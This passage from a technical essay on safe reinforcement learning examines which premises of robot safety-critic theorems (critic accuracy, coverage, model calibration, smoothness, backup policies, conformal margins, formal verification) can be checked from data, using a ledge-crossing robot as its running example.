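*Adversarial search* needs less knowledge of probabilities. An optimiser searches for disturbances that make the robot fall, and each one it finds can serve as a training example for the critic. But the search doesn't show how likely those disturbances are. If it finds none, there is still no bound on the failure probability, because the optimiser may have missed a narrow region of disturbances that cause falls.

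An accident that happens in stages is easier to test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. The same mathematics applies to a fall that happens only if the robot steps on a loose stone, slips, and fails to catch itself. An engineer can run 100 trials for each stage, starting the robot just before it. If the stage being tested doesn't occur in any of the 300 trials, the paper's theorem bounds the probability of the whole sequence in one pass at one in a million, with 95 percent confidence. Reaching the same bound by testing the whole sequence directly would take three million trials.

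This saving depends on what they call the *transport assumption*, that the probabilities measured from the prepared states are upper limits on the probabilities in real use, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Suppose the ledge is icy in 1 percent of crossings, and all three stages always happen on ice and never otherwise. Each stage may then appear to have a probability of 1 percent when tested separately. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the whole accident, but its actual probability is 1 percent.

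The risk is also higher when the effects of mishaps last. Suppose a catastrophe requires three mishaps, each with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt. If every attempt without a mishap erases the effects of earlier mishaps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about one in a billion over 1,000 attempts. If those effects persist, as cracks in a leg would, the risk is about one in 6,000.

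A partial proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that is proved correct except on a small set of inputs. If those inputs make up a thousandth of all cases, a failure rate of one in a million among them gives an overall rate of one in a billion. An engineer then needs about three million clean runs on those inputs instead of three billion on all inputs. Applying this to a robot requires a proof about its behaviour and a way to calculate how often the unproved situations occur.

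### Frequent and tolerable failures

One objection is that the safety-critic theorems were never meant to cover deaths. Srinivasan and colleagues' robots fall over or drop cubes, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues' robots topple blocks. For such failures, χ = 0.03 is a sensible target, and 99 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a fixed policy meets it. The ledge robot could complete these episodes in under 15 minutes. Such failures also happen often enough to train the critic.

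This defence fits the experiments, but the papers describe a more ambitious goal. Srinivasan and colleagues define safety as keeping the probability of a *catastrophic* failure below a threshold. Wendl and colleagues write that agents "simply cannot risk taking actions that lead to catastrophic outcomes", but their theorem limits an average cost.

Srinivasan and colleagues also say that being able to adjust the threshold matters in applications "where failures have varying costs". A designer can easily lower it from 0.05 to 0.000001. But for a failure that occurs once in a million episodes, pretraining would need about 100 million episodes to produce 100 examples, and it would have to take place in a setting where all 100 failures are tolerable.

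## Whether the premises can be checked

A designer who wants to rely on one of these theorems must check whether its premises hold for a particular robot. If a fixed policy completes n independent test runs without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, but most premises concern something else, such as a critic's error in every state. For each premise, the designer needs to know what observation would refute it, how hard that observation is to make, and whether making it requires the robot to fail.

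### Critic accuracy

The usual check on a critic is its Bellman residual, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on a recorded step. An engineer can compute it on held-out data without moving the robot. But Wagener and colleagues' theorem depends on the largest shortfall over all states and actions, and recorded steps only give an average over states the robot has visited.

When failures are rare, even the average squared residual is a weak test, because each recorded step contains one outcome rather than the average over possible outcomes. For an edge step at $p$ = 0.001, after which the robot returns to the wall, the target is 0.99 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. An exact critic has a mean squared residual of 0.000979, and a critic that predicts no risk has one of 0.000980. The second critic's residual is only 0.1 percent worse, but it would let the robot fall in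 39 percent of its crossings.

Averaging the signed differences works better because the random outcomes cancel. Measuring the shortfall at one position with a standard error of 0.0001 takes 100,000 edge steps and 100 falls, the same as estimating $p$. For a ledge with 100 positions, the total is 10 million edge steps and 10,000 falls.

Critics that learn from a distance to failure get a more informative signal from steps on which nothing goes wrong, but they still need to be accurate everywhere. *ConDR* (2026) notes that neural methods of this kind recover the exact value function only as the residual vanishes over the whole domain. Data can refute the premise that a critic is accurate everywhere, since one spot with a large, repeatable shortfall is enough, but no finite set of recorded steps can confirm it.

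### Coverage

With finitely many states, an engineer can count visits to each one. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula, puts the chance that the next state will be new at roughly the share of observations whose state has occurred exactly once. In a continuous space, every observed state has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 100 percent however long the robot has trained. Dividing the ledge into cells makes the counts meaningful again, but a cell 10 centimetres wide counts as visited even if half of it is icy and the robot has never touched that half.

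Out-of-distribution detectors replace counts with a measure of how unusual an input is. Seo and colleagues' filter, for example, treats disagreement between models as a failure. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out that this filter can be too conservative, because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe. A detector makes a more dangerous error when it classifies a hazard as familiar, which will happen if ice looks like dry rock to the camera.

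A detector also works only while the robot is running, because the states that matter depend on policies that don't exist yet. One part of coverage can be calculated before the robot runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can calculate exactly how likely each candidate policy is to take an action, even when the world's response to it is unknown. The ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one measures how well the old data cover the new policy's actions.

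Reweighting old data to match a new policy works well for single decisions, such as one answer to a medical question. In an episode, the ratios from all the steps multiply. Suppose an update raises the share of edge steps from 50 to 57 percent. Reweighting then cuts the effective sample size of old 500-step crossings by a factor of about 16,000, so 10,000 recorded crossings provide less information than one new crossing.

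### Model calibration

Wendl and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model after training to achieve calibration in practice. This takes little data and does not require any falls. An engineer checks how often the true next state lies inside the model's predicted range on held-out steps. If a range that should contain 95 percent of the true next states contains only 90 percent, the engineer widens it.

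Held-out data can establish only that the model is calibrated on average, but the theorem requires calibration at every state and action. If one held-out step in a thousand is on ice and the model is wrong on all of them, its predicted ranges can still be correct 99.9 percent of the time. The learner may later come to prefer the icy route, where those ranges are wrong.

By the 3/n rule, a model with no misses on 3,000 held-out steps could still have a miss rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, it would be wrong at least once in 39 percent of 500-step crossings.

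Noise also makes Wendl and colleagues' premise hard to check, because the premise concerns the underlying function, but a recorded step contains that function plus random noise. If the noise is 10 centimetres, measuring the function to within half a centimetre takes about 400 repetitions of the same action from the same state, and someone would have to return the robot to that state each time.

### Smoothness

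An engineer can estimate a Lipschitz constant by measuring a function at many points and taking the steepest slope between any two. With exact measurements, that slope is a lower bound on the true constant. The proofs need an upper bound, which no finite sample provides, because the function could be steeper between the measured points, as dynamics can be at the edge of a narrow patch of ice.

With noisy measurements, the slopes aren't reliable even as lower limits. Two readings taken 1 centimetre apart, with errors of 1 centimetre in opposite directions, can give a slope of 2 where the function is flat. As with the limit on slope, data can show that a function exceeds the complexity bound $B$ the designer assumed, but never that it stays within it.

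Some theorems require only that something the designer built be smooth. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any action to that of a known safe policy. Their proof requires the new policy to change smoothly as the cap changes, and their construction ensures this. An engineer can also use a neural network's weights to calculate a bound on its slope. Neither calculation shows whether actual safety changes smoothly, which it may not do near a ledge.

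### The backup policy

A backup policy is easier to test because it doesn't change. An engineer can run it from the start state and count failures. 300 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The test can cause failures, but only at the backup policy's own rate and with people standing by.

Runs from the start state are enough to check what Wagener and colleagues' bound assumes. Peng and colleagues assume an expert that is safe in every state, which no number of runs can establish. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the backup policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the limit. Nobody can test this before training, because the purpose of training is to find that best policy.

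A simulator can be started from any state, and failures in it do no harm. How much a simulated test shows then depends on the gap between the simulator and reality. Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on this gap at every state and action, an assumption that is as hard to check as calibration everywhere.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* measured how much depends on the individual backup policy. Its agents learn in two phases. In the first, a safety policy, which serves as the backup, trains in simulation from arbitrary starting states. This takes 2 million steps on a cart that balances a pole and 2.5 million on a drone. Five critics learn how long the safety policy needs to return to a safe region, such as an upright and nearly still pole. In the second phase, the safety policy and its critics stay fixed while another policy learns to reach goals.

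On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the predicted return time, averaged over the worst 10 percent of outcomes, exceeds 70 steps. It gives control back when the prediction for the other policy's action drops below 30 steps. The episode ends when a mistake occurs, meaning that the cart leaves its track or the pole tips too far.

The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart, identical except for the random seed, and ran three explorations of 500,000 steps with each. One policy led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25, and the highest count was 27. On the drone, with three safety policies and three runs each, the counts ranged from 0 to 7. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes on both tasks, but on the cart it reached 98 percent of its goals, compared with about 70 percent for the protected learner.

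Testing one safety policy therefore reveals little about the next one trained in the same way. If all episodes had lasted their full 500 steps, 27 mistakes would mean about one every 37 episodes, and a 100-episode test would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one. But the safety policy might pass such a test when run alone, because it would normally avoid the states that the goal-seeking policy takes the cart to. A realistic test has to include the goal-seeking policy, which doesn't exist before training.

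Every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control. The critics had detected the danger, but too late. Setting both thresholds to 30 steps prevented all mistakes with every seed, but the agent then reached few of its goals.

### Disagreement among critics

In a failed cart episode that the paper presents as typical, the five critics disagreed sharply before the mistake. The paper suggests handing over control when this happens. Monitoring disagreement during operation takes little computation and requires no failures or labels. But the published example is a single episode, so it is unclear how often the critics disagree when no mistake is coming.

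Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share. These five critics learned from the same batches of data and differed only in their initial weights. Such critics tend to disagree where the data leave the answer open, but not where the data support a wrong answer. If the shared data contain no fall, all five will learn that the edge is safe. They would also share errors about ice the camera can't see and falls nobody labelled.

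Giving each critic its own data helps only because it increases the total amount of data. If five critics each learn from a separate 1,000 edge steps at $p$ = 0.001, the chance that none of the data includes a fall is 0.7 percent, the same as for a single critic trained on all 5,000 steps.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Kim and colleagues used to set their spill threshold, can also give a safety critic's predictions a margin for error. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a simulated car that overtakes on a road with oncoming traffic. Their critics predict how far the car will stay from failure if a learned safety policy takes over, with positive values meaning safe. The procedure has four steps:

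1. Collect states that the critic hasn't trained on, one from each of many runs.
2. Run the safety policy from each state and record by how much the critic overstated safety. If it didn't, record 0.
3. Sort these errors. With $n$ errors and a tolerated miss rate τ, the margin is the error in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\tau)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For 99 errors and τ = 0.05, that is the 95th.
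4. Subtract the margin from every later prediction, and switch to the safety policy if the result isn't above zero.

The new error then exceeds the margin with probability at most τ. This requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of being among the top five. The bound requires no other assumption about the critic or the environment. Errors from successive steps of one run aren't exchangeable, which is why the procedure's first step takes only one state per run.

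The guarantee is again an average over states. It also provides almost no assurance for a critic that predicts a rare 0-or-1 failure. Suppose the robot falls in 3 percent of calibration runs and τ is 0.05. A critic that always predicts zero risk has no error in 97 percent of the runs, so its margin is zero and it satisfies the guarantee. Detecting the problem would require a τ below the failure rate and calibration data that includes failures.

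Tabbara and colleagues trained five critics that differed only in their random seed. They calibrated each on 10,000 states, then tested it in 50 runs with τ = 0.06:

| Critic | Conformal margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

Without a filter, the car had a violation in 46 percent of runs. Ranking the critics by margin gave the same order as ranking them by violation rate, although neighbouring critics among the best four differ by only one run. Calibration identified the bad critic but didn't repair it. Tabbara and colleagues think critic 2's large margin made it hand over to its safety policy too early, in situations where that policy had little training.

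They also combined all five critics and let the ordinary controller act if at least one calibrated critic rated the next state as safe. Violations occurred in 2 of 50 runs (4 percent), close to the rate for the best single critic. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 12 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Why policy updates break the guarantee

Adding the margin changes when the filter switches, so the car visits different states from those in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can violate exchangeability. They address this by freezing the calibrated policy and counting failures in fresh runs. A learner that keeps changing would need new runs after every update.

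*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the margin causes the failure. In terms of the ledge, the robot starts up to 1 metre from the drop, and its model has the steering reversed, so a command that the model predicts will move it away takes it closer. The calibration policy always sends a gentle command towards the drop, so the robot moves away and never falls. The engineer measures the model's error on these runs and sets a margin that covers the error in 90 percent of them. To satisfy this margin, the controller sends a strong command away from the drop, and the robot falls every time.

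The margin determines the controller, which determines the robot's path, which determines the model errors that the margin has to cover. To break this circular dependence, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for how much the error can grow when the policy changes. The allowance resembles the last term in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound and has a similar weakness, because it grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the distance between nearby paths can grow by a factor of $e$ every second, it can grow by a factor of about 3,000 over an 8-second crossing.

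The usual way to calculate the allowance also requires Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, so testing one premise depends on another that data can't confirm. The method needs new calibration runs for each update. At 95 percent confidence, the formula requires at least 1,665 runs per update for a failure limit of 3 percent, and about 1.5 trillion for a limit of one in a million.

Prinster and colleagues instead reweight data from a known safe policy and choose the least conservative new policy whose estimated risk stays within the limit. Their guarantee needs less data because it limits only the average risk. For a policy identical to the safe one, 33 clean decisions satisfy their test for a 3 percent limit, whereas establishing that limit with 95 percent confidence takes 99 clean runs. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's actions don't change the distribution of situations it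 faces. That is reasonable for medical questions but not for a robot whose steps determine its next position.

The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the data, and 20 observations already have more than $10^{18}$ orderings, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to the exact weights. The 2026 paper's own guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average, but only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, so it doesn't cover early training. Like the guarantee from Prinster and colleagues, it assumes a known safe fallback.

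Huriot and colleagues avoid assuming exchangeability by adjusting the margin while the system runs. After each step, their filter compares the critic's prediction with a target computed from the next observation. If the critic was too optimistic by more than the margin, the filter tends to widen the margin. Otherwise, it gradually narrows the margin. In the long run, the share of steps with such misses approaches the chosen rate for any sequence of observations, even if the policy changes. At the settings in their experiments, the share after 1,000 steps is within about 2 percentage points of the chosen rate.

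The target for the critic's estimate comes mostly from the same critic's estimate for the next state. If the critic rates every state as safe, its estimates remain consistent until the robot is about to fall. Huriot and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify the safety policy. In a simulated driving task, it reduced unsafe steps per 1,000 from 140 with a fixed threshold to 20, though the car reached somewhat fewer goals. Both counts relied on the learned critic, so they leave out any danger it missed.

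### Proofs about learned functions

Formal verification can prove that a condition holds in every state of a continuous space. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify neural networks that mark out a safe region. The proof has to show that the region contains no unsafe state and that, from each state in the region, some available action keeps the system inside it.

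Their verifier divides the state space into small pieces. In each piece, it computes upper and lower limits on the network's output, on its slope and on the system's motion. If the limits aren't tight enough to prove the condition, it divides the piece further. This doesn't require running the robot. Wagener and colleagues' one-sided condition also has to hold for every state and action, so in principle a similar method could bound the critic slack σ directly.

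The computation needed for checking grows quickly with size. Vertovec and colleagues handle larger networks than earlier solver-based methods, but identify network size and the number of state dimensions as the two bottlenecks. Published proofs have mostly covered systems with fewer than ten dimensions, whereas *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* trains safety functions for problems with up to 80. Dividing each of 80 dimensions into ten parts would split the state space into $10^{80}$ pieces.

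A proof also needs equations for the system's motion. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) learns these from sampled data, then alternates between searching for states that violate the condition and retraining the network on them. The proof applies to the learned model. It covers the real robot only if the model is accurate everywhere, so the guarantee again depends on the calibration premise. Each change to the network also requires a new proof, so verification suits the critic of a fixed backup policy better than the critic of a policy that is still learning.

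### Labels and resets

To test the failure signal, someone has to watch the robot as well as examine its data. If the robot falls in 4 percent of crossings and half the falls go unlabelled, about 2 percent of the crossings labelled safe contain a fall. Someone who watches 150 of the crossings labelled safe, or about 20 minutes of video, has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. The inspection only finds harm that the inspector recognises and that happens on camera, so it would miss a joint that breaks a month later.

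Resets are easier to check. The robot can perform the same short routine at the start of every episode, and a change in its movements suggests lasting damage. But this routine can show how a fall affects later episodes only after the robot has fallen.

Several premises appear twice in the table, because a weak version is checkable and the version in the theorem isn't.

| When | Premise | Test | Does the test need failures? |
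|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Backup policy rarely fails from the start state | Repeated runs of the fixed policy | No, but it risks them |
| Before training | Smoothness of the agent's own policy or critic | Calculation from the network | No |
| Before training | Fixed critic is consistent everywhere with a given model | Formal verification, for small systems | No |
| Only while running | Critic is accurate on average where the agent goes | Signed Bellman residuals | Yes, about 100 per position for rare falls |
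| Only while running | Data cover the states the agent meets | Novelty detectors, disagreement among critics | No, but shared errors go unnoticed |
| Only while running | Model is calibrated on average where the agent goes | Held-out steps | No |
| Only while running | Resets restore the robot | The same routine in every episode | Yes, to detect damage from falls |
| Not from data | Critic error is small in every real state and for every action | None; data can only refute it | Yes, to refute it for rare failures |
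| Not from data | Model is calibrated everywhere | None; data can only refute it | No, but the robot must visit the dangerous places |
| Not from data | Lipschitz constants and complexity of the true dynamics | None; data give at best lower limits | No, but the same visits are necessary |
| Not from data | Backup policy is safe from every state | None; runs can only refute it | Yes, to refute it |
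| Not from data | Failure labels are complete | Inspection by people, for harm they can recognise | Yes |
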